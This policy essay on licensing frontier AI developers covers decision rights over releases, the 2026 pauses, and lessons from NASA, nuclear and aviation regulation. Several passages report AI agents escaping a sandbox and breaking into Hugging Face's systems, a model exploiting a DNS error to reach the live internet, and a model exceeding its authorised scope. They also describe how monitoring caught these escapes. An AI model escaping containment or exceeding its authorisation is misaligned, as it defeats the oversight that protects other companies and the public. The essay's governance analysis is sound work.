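The people who propose a restart are usually those whose work has stopped, so they need to show more than that time has passed. OpenAI has given a fair example of the evidence they could offer. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing escaped from their sandbox, a closed computing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded activity with its new monitoring switched on, and the monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes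 after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems (Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*). This evidence is useful, but OpenAI built the monitoring after the incident, and another escape might look quite different.

### What the companies have written down

Three developers' frameworks show how differently they allocate these decisions.

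| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 (2025) |
| Status | OpenAI began rewriting it by August 2026 | Anthropic replaced it in February 2026 | The version in METR's comparison of December 2025 |
| Who decides | Company leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | Company councils, such as the AGI Safety Council |
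| Role of the board | A committee oversees decisions | The company informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead | Little or none in writing |
| Conditions for halting development | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Anthropic column describes the allocation under a policy the company has since replaced. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic's new policy dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The entry on Google DeepMind's councils comes from the February 2025 version of its framework. A council can be a good adviser, but it is harder to hold responsible than a named person if a release goes wrong.

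OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allocates these decisions in the most detail. The Safety Advisory Group receives a report on a new model's capabilities and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It then assesses the safeguards and can recommend deployment, ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards, after which leadership decides. The company documents the group's decision and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary, with some limits for very sensitive information.

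The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, left a little less to leadership's judgment. OpenAI scored each model after adding safeguards, and could deploy only those that scored "medium" or below and keep developing only those that scored "high" or below (MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023)). Under the 2025 version, the test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This is probably a better test, since a dangerous model behind strong safeguards may be safer than a weaker one with none. But sensible people can disagree about what is sufficient, so it matters more who decides.

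The same version lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. An executive who is losing customers to that rival is badly placed to make this judgement. A licence could require the full board to decide and tell the regulator beforehand.

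OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy California's SB-53 and the EU's code of practice. It requires the company to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and to list foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. A licence could usefully require the same list, because the company would then know in advance when to reopen a decision. For example, a justification might rest on the claim that users cannot get round a filter, and would lapse as soon as somebody published a way to do it.

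This second document is much weaker on who decides. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible in the EU, and gives the Irish company's directors oversight of systemic risk for EU purposes. It names no individual and does not give the Irish directors an explicit power to stop a release. It refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI is rewriting, for further detail on deployment decisions.

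So a document written for regulators depends on a voluntary one for its most important rule. Anthropic also keeps its compliance framework for SB-53 separate from its own scaling policy. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a sign that the company will write one version for the law and another "for real". The reasons may be innocent, since legal documents tend to promise only what the law demands. Even so, the licence itself should specify who makes which decisions, and the company should need the regulator's consent to change this.

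OpenAI's rules on changing its second document show why requiring consent would help. Any of several executives, or the advisory group, may propose a change, and the legal department oversees the process. OpenAI presents material changes to the board's committee "for oversight" and publishes them within 30 days. Under these rules, a company could loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and publish the change a month later, unless the committee objected in time.

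OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out a newer arrangement, in which a model needs one safety review to move from research to internal use and another to move from internal use to public release. These stages closely match two of the five decisions. But OpenAI wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. If "may" means that someone chooses when to consult the group, that person has more power than the group.

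### The decisions of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work they wanted to do, although no licence required it. These pauses show what written rules on who may decide would have added.

OpenAI's first pause came after the Hugging Face incident, when it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It assessed each piece of work separately before letting it resume. On 7 August it determined that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its framework. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather more evidence about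 the models' behaviour (Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026)).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the incident and the preliminary evidence about Astra as the reasons. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not continue their work until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). Her statement rightly puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue a run, but it does not specify who judged whether a run met the requirements, or whether anyone could appeal.

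Astra also tested OpenAI's 2025 framework, which required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August it was still rewriting the framework, and a significant amount of Astra-related research remained paused, while some Astra training that met the new security standard went ahead (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*; Help Net Security). On 1 September OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical and set out the required safeguards in *Path to Astra*.

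Whether OpenAI kept to its rule in August depends on when a model that "may" be Critical counts as Critical, and on whether the new security standard was a specified safeguard. OpenAI decided both questions itself. A licence could settle the first by applying the rule from the day anyone in the second line reports that they cannot rule out that the model has reached the Critical threshold.

On 20 September an OpenAI model in training exploited a configuration error in the DNS, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, and reached the live internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, Business Today reported. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. A week after the stop began, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives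 guidelines on the evidence developers should have before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI called its approach an "aspirational north star", so it was not yet a requirement for restarting a run.

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra, saying it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI mostly uses "we" in its announcements, so outsiders cannot tell whether the advisory group recommended the delay, whether executives disagreed, or whether the board's committee used its power to hold up a release. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases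 kan blokkeren* described that power when OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks in the summer, according to its post of 31 August. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic continued small-scale research and said it would delay again if the improvements were insufficient in January, Mynavi News reported.

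Outsiders cannot easily check this pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, that nobody will see the day pretraining starts, and that the company alone decides when the work is good enough. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to investors in its listing documents of 26 October, which said it had recently delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month. The blogger accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. This inference is reasonable, and it suggests that even a modest duty to report a decision to someone who can punish a lie would make pauses more credible.

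Some commercial work also continued during the pause. Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. This does not prove that the delay was for show, because a company can sensibly delay a more dangerous future model while selling a current one. But it makes the delay's cost hard to estimate, and outsiders mainly want to know whether the company is willing to bear a cost.

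Anthropic is also testing a rule that for 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants a longer waiting period in law. According to Tech Trenches, the company itself decides which research is exempt. A written allocation could give that decision to the safety officer, who could record each project she exempts and why.

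Amodei's broader promise has the same gap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He does not define "we" there. The head of safety might conclude that AI cannot be built safely long before the chief executive does, or the trust's directors might conclude this while the founders do not. The promise would then mean little unless someone had already settled whose belief counted.

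### NASA's technical authority

NASA faced a similar question after the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. Engineers asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers never obtained them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in August 2003 that the engineers had been required to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when the managers should have had to show that it was safe.

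The board recommended an independent technical engineering authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently check whether the shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs.

The power over waivers was perhaps the most useful part. Before the accident, the shuttle programme could accept repeated foam strikes as a normal maintenance matter because the people who wanted to launch also decided which departures from the requirements were tolerable. An AI company could apply the same lesson by letting its safety function own the release tests and grant any exemptions, so that a release manager who wanted to skip a test would have to ask someone who gained nothing from the release.

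NASA set up such an authority in 2005 under its chief engineer, who delegated power over particular systems to senior specialists. NASA soon reorganised it under a new administrator, Michael Griffin. Technical authority now runs through engineering, safety, and health and medical staff, and much of the engineering authority passes through NASA's field centres. This is less separate than the board had asked for, because the centres also help to run the programmes. But staff kept a protected route for formal dissent, which can go up to the administrator.

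The arrangement faced a serious test in June 2006, before the shuttle's second flight after the accident. NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both put their opposition to launching on record, because foam could still break off one part of the fuel tank. Griffin decided to launch anyway. The two men did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle flew in July and returned safely.

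The safe return does not show that Griffin was right, since shuttles had also returned safely after earlier foam strikes. The episode is more useful as an example of a good record, because everyone knew who had objected, what they feared, why they accepted the decision and who was responsible for it. No comparable record is public for any of the 2026 decisions at OpenAI or Anthropic. But the technical authority did not stop the launch, so a licence meant to give objections more effect must make them delay the release, at least for a while.

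### How many reviewers, and who can veto

Adding reviewers catches more problems but also stops more sound releases. Suppose three reviewers examine each release, and each has a 60% chance of catching a serious flaw. If they work independently, all three miss the flaw in 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of cases, so at least one catches it in 93.6%.

Now suppose that each reviewer also objects wrongly to 10% of sound releases. If any one of them can veto, a sound release goes ahead only when all three approve it, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of cases. The company therefore loses 27.1% of its sound releases. Other voting rules give different results:

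| Rule | Flawed releases stopped | Sound releases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, who can veto | 60% | 10% |
| Three reviewers, any one can veto | 93.6% | 27.1% |
| Three reviewers, two must object | 64.8% | 2.8% |
| Three reviewers, all must object | 21.6% | 0.1% |

Requiring two objections beats a single reviewer on both measures. Letting any one reviewer veto a release may be better still, depending on how many releases are flawed and how bad the flaws are. Suppose 10 of a company's next 100 releases are flawed. Letting any reviewer veto would stop about three more flawed releases than the two-objection rule, but also about 22 more sound ones. Holding back about seven sound models to stop one flawed release seems worthwhile if the flaw could help someone start a pandemic, but not if it would only embarrass the company.

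The harm from wrongly stopping a release also depends on whether the release is blocked or only delayed. A company loses much more if it can never release a sound model than if it has to spend another week testing it. A licence could therefore let any one reviewer delay a release for further tests, but require two to block it after seeing the results. The further tests would resolve many of the mistaken objections, as long as they were good enough to distinguish sound models from unsafe ones.

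These figures depend heavily on the reviewers' errors being independent. Suppose all three read the same test report, and only 70% of flaws show up in it. If each reviewer notices those flaws about 86% of the time, each still catches 60% of all flaws, but together they catch only 69.8%, and adding reviewers could never raise that above 70%. The same applies to false alarms. If the report contains a misleading warning for 12% of sound releases, and each reviewer acts on it five times out of six, each wrongly objects to 10% of sound releases, and at least one of the three objects to 11.9%.

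A fourth reviewer of the same report therefore adds much less than a second report would. The outside assessors OpenAI brought in during November 2026 seem likely to provide some separate evidence. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will look for signs that models might covertly work against their developers, with access to some unreleased models and training data. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Transluce's work starts from OpenAI's evidence, but it can reveal what those evaluations missed.

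Restrictions on the assessors' access limit their independence, though. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that their scope is very narrow and only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an OpenAI employee whom the company has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, its assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask for more contacts and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If OpenAI chooses both the data and the people an assessor sees, the assessor will probably tend to miss what OpenAI's own staff miss.

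### Objections to written authority

The objection that a list of approvals makes a company slow to respond is a good reason to treat stopping and starting differently. OpenAI already does this for suspicious activity by its models. Help Net Security reported that when OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. According to IT之家, a central control can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order.

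A licence could copy this asymmetry and let any trained person on duty stop a run, while requiring a formal decision to restart it. It could also let the company tighten a filter at once and complete the paperwork later. Otherwise the approval process would delay the repairs it was meant to encourage. Delay still has drawbacks. OpenAI's new security standards caused significant costs and delays to its research, and a company that waits may lose ground to a rival that does not. These drawbacks are easier to accept if the same rules bind the rival, which is one advantage of a licence over a pledge.

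Another objection is that when several people must approve a decision, each may leave the hard work to the others. As a rough test, if having colleagues made each of the three reviewers less careful, so that each caught 40% of flaws instead of 60%, a rule that let any one of them veto would still catch 78.4%. Each reviewer's rate would have to fall to about 26% before the three did worse than one careful reviewer. But a rule that required two objections would catch only 35.2%, compared with 60% for one careful reviewer. Diffused responsibility is therefore a much stronger argument against committees that vote than against separate people who can each veto.

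The draft allocation is meant to reduce the problem by giving every decision to one person, usually the chief executive, who cannot later say that a committee decided. Reviewers could also sign separate opinions before seeing each other's, which would keep their judgements more independent and show the auditors which of them had done the work.

The most difficult objection is that people often make the real decision before the formal one. By the time a company holds its release meeting, it may have booked the launch event, promised the model to large customers and told investors to expect it. Managers of the space shuttle Columbia's last flight had largely concluded that the foam that struck it was not a danger before the analysis was complete, and later meetings mostly confirmed that view. Training runs have the same problem, because a company may commit billions of dollars to chips and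 power long before anyone proposes to start one.

A licence can make it a little harder for a company to commit itself to a training run or release before the formal decision. It could forbid the company to announce a release date until the safety officer had signed her certificate. It could also treat a very large purchase of computing power as part of the proposal to train, so that the company had to consult the safety officer before spending the money. Auditors could compare the date of each decision record with the dates of the invitations, contracts and press releases that depended on it, and if the contracts regularly came first, the records would be evidence against the company.

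Internal messages would give the best evidence of when people had actually decided. Von Arx notes that none of OpenAI's embedded assessors can read the company's Slack. A regulator could require access to the relevant messages after an incident, or let an outside assessor sample them, but employees who knew this might have frank conversations by phone instead.

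## Regulators' control over reorganising safety teams

Rules about who may stop a release work only if the people they name keep their posts, staff and computing power. A developer could show the licensing authority a 40-person safety team in March, get its licence, and move the team into product engineering in April. A continuing requirement to keep a separate safety team would stop the company from abolishing it, but the company could still cut it to five people or give its members mostly other work. To prevent this, a licence has to control reorganisations too.

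### Safety teams that AI companies have dissolved

Most of the public examples of reorganised safety teams come from OpenAI. In July 2023 it set up the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power, and Fortune reported that OpenAI had never delivered what it promised.

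Other teams have gone the same way:

| Team | Date | Where the staff went | What the company said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Responsible AI team | November 2023 | Mostly to generative AI products | It would keep investing in responsible AI |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | May 2024 | Other research teams | Spreading the work across its research would help it meet its safety goals |
| OpenAI's AGI Readiness team | October 2024 | Other teams | It supported the leader's decision to do policy research elsewhere |
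| OpenAI's Model Behavior team, about 14 people | September 2025 | The team that refines models after pretraining | The work belonged closer to core model development |
| OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, six or seven people | February 2026 | Other teams | This was a routine reorganisation |

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, wrote when he left that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready. The Model Behavior team shaped the models' personality, including their tendency to flatter users, and the Mission Alignment team explained the company's mission to staff and the public.

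The companies' reasons have some merit, since safety researchers can often do more good when they work closely with the people building the models. But the public learned of these decisions only after the companies had made them, and could not check whether any safety work had stopped.

### Licence Condition 36

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses Britain's nuclear sites, and every site licence includes a condition on reorganisation. ONR's *LC 36*, a guide for inspectors, reproduces the condition, which requires the licensee to provide enough money and staff to operate safely. The licensee must also control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety, grade each change by its safety significance, and document why the change is safe. ONR can order the licensee to halt a change, which may not resume without ONR's consent.

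The company compares each change with its nuclear baseline, a record of the posts, roles and skills it needs to manage safety. According to ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025), the baseline should cover the people who govern safety, write safety documents and oversee contractors, as well as those who work on the plant. The company must show that the person in each post can realistically do the work, after allowing for leave, sickness, training and other duties.

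ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) sets out four illustrative grades:

| Category | If the change goes badly | Example | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major fall in safety standards, perhaps with effects beyond the site | Merging with another company, or outsourcing much of a safety function | Wait for ONR's agreement |
| 2 | Significant fall, affecting much of the site | Reorganising a whole department, or cutting a safety team significantly | File the proposal at least 20 working days ahead, and wait if ONR decides to review it |
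| 3 | Minor fall, affecting one plant or department | Making a small cut to a team | Record it in a register that ONR can sample |
| 4 | Little or no effect | Moving staff when a project ends | Record it in the same register |

The company must grade the change as if its planned precautions did not exist, and choose the higher grade in borderline cases. Someone independent then checks the grade. The company must also watch for "salami slicing", in which managers split a major change into small ones that each look harmless.

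For a significant change, the company writes down its reasons, the risks of the new structure and of the transition to it, and a plan. The plan lists enablers, steps that must happen first, such as training a replacement. It should also include early warning signs, such as rising overtime or a growing maintenance backlog, and where possible a way to reverse the change.

The procedure also applies to the board and senior executives. ONR's examples of risky changes include removing the head of safety from the executive team. Replacing one person with an equally qualified successor does not normally count as a change, but several replacements in one area might.

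ONR's power to agree to individual changes comes mostly from arrangements that each company writes and ONR accepts. These "derived" powers have no formal legal basis of their own. The power to halt a change is in the licence itself, but ONR expects to use it rarely. An AI licence should probably include both powers, because AI companies have no history of accepting such arrangements.

### What happened at British Energy and Sellafield

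British Energy took over eight nuclear power stations when the government privatised them in 1996, and ran them through two licensed subsidiaries. By January 2000 it had cut just over 1,000 jobs, according to Hansard (2000), the record of debates and answers in Parliament. In 1998 it also proposed to combine the subsidiaries' technical teams. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, let the company combine the boards and some functions that did not affect safety, but withheld agreement on the rest until it had audited both subsidiaries.

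The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2000), an American group opposed to nuclear power, filed a copy of the audit report with the US regulator. In 1997 and early 1998 the inspectorate had examined the companies' procedures for managing change and found them generally acceptable. In 1999 the auditors examined the effects of the cuts and interviewed more than 250 people.

The companies had planned the cuts expecting less work after privatisation. At the English subsidiary the work had not fallen as expected, and the company was filling the gaps with contractors, some of whom it had recently let go. It had never formally established the minimum skills it needed to keep, and several key areas depended on a single expert.

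Managers at both companies had also weakened the enablers. For example, they changed a requirement to train a replacement before someone left to a requirement to "provide training", with no deadline. They sometimes signed the justification after the person had left.

The inspectorate required both companies to stop cutting staff until they could show that their forecasts of future work were reliable and that their procedures would protect safety. It found no immediate danger at the power stations and praised the staff's commitment to safety. The audit produced 103 recommendations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *The strategy of closure*.

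Condition 36 did not exist when the auditors visited. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the inspectorate added it to all site licences in August 1999, and the chief inspector, Laurence Williams, told a parliamentary committee that it would help control restructuring in the industry. The British Energy case therefore shows why the inspectorate wanted the condition and that stopping a reorganisation can be practical, but it does not show how well the condition has worked since.

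The later record at Sellafield, a large nuclear site in north-west England, is mixed. In November 2023 inspectors looked at a change affecting the engineers who support its spent fuel unit. Managers had made changes before anyone approved them, and had held a meeting without a quorum despite significant objections from a key stakeholder. The unit was also short of about 42% of its reliability engineers, who deal with ageing equipment. ONR (2023) rated compliance Amber and decided to seek improvement. Inspectors who visited a different part of the site in December 2024 rated compliance there Green, according to ONR's *Sellafield* (2025).

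Sellafield also abandoned a plan, agreed with the Treasury, to cut its workforce from 11,600 to 9,100 by 2031. Civil Service World's *NAO*, a report on the National Audit Office's findings, says that the site's safety-assurance team had warned in 2022 that the site was "becoming increasingly unsafe". It is hard to know how much the licence condition contributed to this decision, but the team's warning is the kind of evidence that Condition 36 requires a company to consider before it cuts staff.

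These cases suggest that an AI authority should inspect reorganisations afterwards as well as approve them beforehand. The inspectorate had found British Energy's procedure generally acceptable, but the company's managers still misused it.

### Merging a 40-person safety team

Suppose a licensed AI developer wants to merge its 40-person safety team into product engineering without cutting any jobs. The team has 22 people who test models, six who propose danger thresholds and write safety reports, eight who build monitoring systems, and four who maintain the testing software. Executives say the merger would help the company fix problems earlier.

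The company's baseline would list these 40 posts, the skills each one needs, the time each person has for safety work, and the computing power reserved for tests. Nuclear baselines focus on people, but AI testers can do little without computing power.

The merger would be at least Category 2, because it affects a whole department. It looks more like Category 1, since this team's independence was part of the reason the authority granted the licence. Any plan to keep the testers independent after the merger would not affect the grade, because planned precautions do not count towards it.

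An adapted procedure might look like this:

| Step | Time | What the company produces | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | Week 1 | A short description of the merger and its worst plausible effects | Someone outside both teams |
| Risk assessment | Weeks 2 to 4 | Staffing before and after, interviews with the team, alternatives, and a plan for reversing the merger | Safety officer |
| Internal decision | Week 5 | The safety officer's written opinion and the committee's vote | Board safety committee |
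| Filing | Weeks 6 to 9 | All of the above, unedited | Licensing authority, within 20 working days |
| Staged move | Weeks 10 to 22 | Monthly figures on tests, delays and resignations | Safety officer and the authority |

The 20 days come from ONR's minimum notice for Category 2 changes. ONR sets no fixed time for Category 1, and an AI company would reasonably want one. The licence could let the authority extend its review once, by another 20 working days, if it gave reasons. The company would then wait nine to 13 weeks before moving anybody.

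The staffing comparison would probably reveal the biggest problem. Suppose the company has 22 testers, and the final tests for a major model take 48 person-weeks, with three weeks allowed for them. The company needs 16 testers working full time, or 20 if leave, training and meetings reduce each person's availability to 80%.

After the merger, product managers expect the testers to spend half their available time on product work. The company still has 22 testers, so an organisation chart would show no loss, but each tester now has only 40% of her time for safety tests. In three weeks they can do about 26 person-weeks of work, or 55% of the tests. Finishing all of them would take about five and a half weeks.

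The authority could agree to part of the plan. It might let the company move the eight monitoring engineers and the four people who maintain the testing software, because they mostly build things. It could refuse to let the company move the testers and the people who set thresholds, because a product manager would control their time and promotion if they moved. Or it could let the company embed the testers with the engineers, as long as the testers still reported to the safety officer.

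The authority should not decide whom the company hires or how the company arranges its other engineering teams. To refuse a merger of teams, it should have to identify the safety work that the merger would weaken. Otherwise it could refuse any change it found unfamiliar.

The company might try to avoid the procedure by moving four testers a month. Each transfer would look like a small cut, which is usually Category 3. The licence could require the company to grade the combined changes to a team over 12 months. Changes imposed by a parent company need the same treatment, since a licensed developer may belong to a much larger business. ONR found a lack of clarity in how the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body that owns Sellafield, was managing a reorganisation of its own group.

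An approval procedure cannot keep people from resigning. Once the 40 staff hear about the merger, the best testers may leave for a competitor long before the authority replies. A rule like the one for vacant officer posts would then require the company to replace them or stop the work that depends on them. Condition 36 similarly requires a licensee to have enough staff at all times, whether or not it has reorganised.

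Such a procedure might not have saved OpenAI's Superalignment team. Its leaders had already resigned when the company dissolved it. The team also studied future systems, so a baseline limited to testing current models would not have included it. ONR's definition covers posts with a delayed effect on safety, and an AI authority could interpret this to include long-term research. That case would be harder to make for the Mission Alignment team. The procedure would probably have covered at most two or three of the five teams in the table.

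### Minimum spending on safety research

Legislators worried about safety teams shrinking could instead require companies to spend a minimum amount on safety. In October 2026 Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator in California, put forward the Frontier AI Safety Act. It would require major developers to devote a percentage of their research to safety, report their spending publicly and undergo independent verification, according to *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*, a report by the San Francisco public radio station KALW. The report does not give the percentage.

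A spending floor is simpler to enforce than an approval procedure because the authority checks only one figure a year, and the company can reorganise as often as it likes. The floor also protects research whose value is hard to show in advance, such as Superalignment's, because the company does not need to prove that any particular project is necessary.

The strength of a percentage commitment depends on what it is a percentage of. OpenAI promised Superalignment 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, not 20% of what it had later. Like a fixed reserve for testing, that amount would shrink relative to the total, to about 5% within a year if the company's computing power grew as fast as the computing power used in training runs. A legal floor should therefore apply to current spending or computing power, and probably to both, because a company could meet a spending target with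 salaries and give its researchers very few chips.

The harder problem is deciding what counts as safety research. Suppose a company has a research budget of $10 billion and the law requires it to spend at least 10% of that on safety research. The company spends $300 million on dangerous-capability tests and research into controlling models. If it then relabels $500 million of work on training models to follow instructions and $200 million of data-centre security as safety research, it can report the required $1 billion without spending any more.

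These labels would have some truth to them, since a model that follows instructions better is often safer, and secure data centres make dangerous models harder to steal. But the company would have paid for both anyway, because customers want obedient models and it wants to protect its trade secrets. A company could also shrink the budget that the floor applies to. If it reclassified $7 billion of large training runs from research to production, its original $300 million would already be 10% of the remaining research budget.

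A law could define safety work more narrowly by listing the activities that count, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, studying whether models deceive their developers, and checking safeguards. It could exclude work that mainly improves a product, and require the company to publish a list of projects with their budgets. Verifiers could then sample some projects and ask the researchers what they worked on. Mixed projects would still cause disputes, since a method that makes a model more honest also makes it easier to sell. Counting half of each mixed project as safety work would be crude but workable.

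A floor also does little to protect any particular team, since a company could meet it while dissolving its testing team and giving the money to researchers who have no say over releases. The approval procedure protects the posts in the baseline but doesn't make the company add more as its models become more dangerous. A licence could use both, with a low floor and a narrow definition.

California may also adopt broader rules. On 18 November the state recommended legislation that would include safety and security standards and ongoing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Ongoing oversight would be a better way to approve reorganisations than an annual spending report.

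### Objections to approving reorganisations

AI companies reorganise far more often than nuclear operators do, so they could reasonably object that waiting for approval would slow them down. Grading changes by their significance for safety solves much of this problem. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects few changes to fall into the top category, and most would only go into a register. A developer that made 100 relevant changes a year might have to submit only five or ten to the regulator.

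Nuclear regulators also deal with companies that change quickly. A company building a new power station may reorganise several times before the station opens, and ONR accepts that the company may not get this "right first time". ONR wants the company's procedure for managing reorganisations to be flexible, but expects it to have been working for about 12 months before the company gets a licence. ONR assessed the Hinkley Point C developer's arrangements in this way before deciding whether to license it.

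An AI company could similarly ask the authority to approve a plan for a year of growth, then make individual changes under it without filing each one separately. Changes that gave a safety team more people or more authority could take effect at once, with the paperwork following within a week. But the plans themselves can be unsound, as British Energy's assumption about falling workloads shows. An AI developer may predict that its models will soon do most of the testing. Before reassigning its human testers, it should have to show that the models find the flaws those testers found.

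Another objection is that requiring approval would preserve bad structures. The baseline would protect existing teams, and managers might keep a useless one because removing it was too much trouble. ONR partly addresses this by telling inspectors to check that the baseline justifies the organisation's size and structure, rather than assume that the current ones are adequate. An authority that followed this advice would ask whether the company could still do the safety work after a change.

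Regulators' control over reorganisations could also discourage companies from creating teams they might later struggle to dissolve. OpenAI might have hesitated to announce Superalignment if a regulator could have held it to the plan. ONR partly addresses this problem under Condition 36 by allowing temporary changes with a fixed duration, a review date and an exit strategy. Under a similar rule, a developer could set up an experimental safety team for two years and close it afterwards without a full approval, if it had declared this plan at the start. The authority would have to make sure that companies did not label all their safety teams temporary.

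The regulator may also know too little to judge a reorganisation. Inspectors could spot many of the failures at British Energy and Sellafield without specialist knowledge, such as managers approving a departure after the person had left, or a meeting lacking a quorum. Judging whether a subsidiary could safely depend on one expert did require specialist knowledge, and the inspectorate had specialists who could do it.

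An AI authority could draw on some of the industry's expertise. The Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025) is a good-practice guide by a cross-industry working group that includes ONR. Inspectors treat arrangements that follow the guide as sufficient for compliance. This saves the regulator a lot of work, but relying on an industry guide would be riskier in AI, where a handful of companies would write it for themselves.

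The authority could also measure the effect of a merger. Before the merger, an outside tester could secretly plant 20 flaws in a model and its safeguards and count how many the safety team found. Three months afterwards, the tester could repeat the test with 20 new flaws of similar difficulty. A drop from 14 flaws found to 9 could be chance, so it should lead to more tests and questions instead of an automatic reversal. A drop from 14 to 3 would give the authority a strong reason to make the company undo the merger.

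## Accountable executives and safety management systems in aviation

Aviation law requires each airline to name one person who controls its money and staff and who answers for safety. This makes it harder for executives to pass responsibility to one another. If a licensed AI developer had no such person and let its safety team shrink, the head of testing might tell the authority that she had asked for more staff, the finance director that he never saw the request, and the chief executive that he had left staffing to them.

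It also requires the airline to run a safety management system, a documented process for finding hazards, controlling the risks, checking that the controls work and correcting them when they do not.

### The named people behind a certificate

An American airline needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the national aviation regulator. Section 119.65 of the federal aviation rules (eCFR, *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter*) requires a certificate holder to have a qualified, full-time director of safety, director of operations, chief pilot for each category of aircraft, director of maintenance and chief inspector, or people in equivalent positions. The FAA checks their résumés before it certifies the airline, according to its *Required Management Personnel Qualification Summary Forms and Quality Audit Forms*.

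The airline must list the five managers by name in its operating manual, along with their duties and authority, and tell the FAA within 10 days if one of them leaves. But section 119.65 gives the director of safety very little independence, because it does not specify whom she reports to or protect her from dismissal.

The accountable executive comes from a separate set of rules, in the eCFR's *Part 5—Safety Management Systems*. Section 5.25 defines this person by four tests, whatever other job he has. He must:

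- have final authority over the operations that the certificate covers;
- control the money those operations need;
- control the staff they need;
- keep ultimate responsibility for their safety performance.

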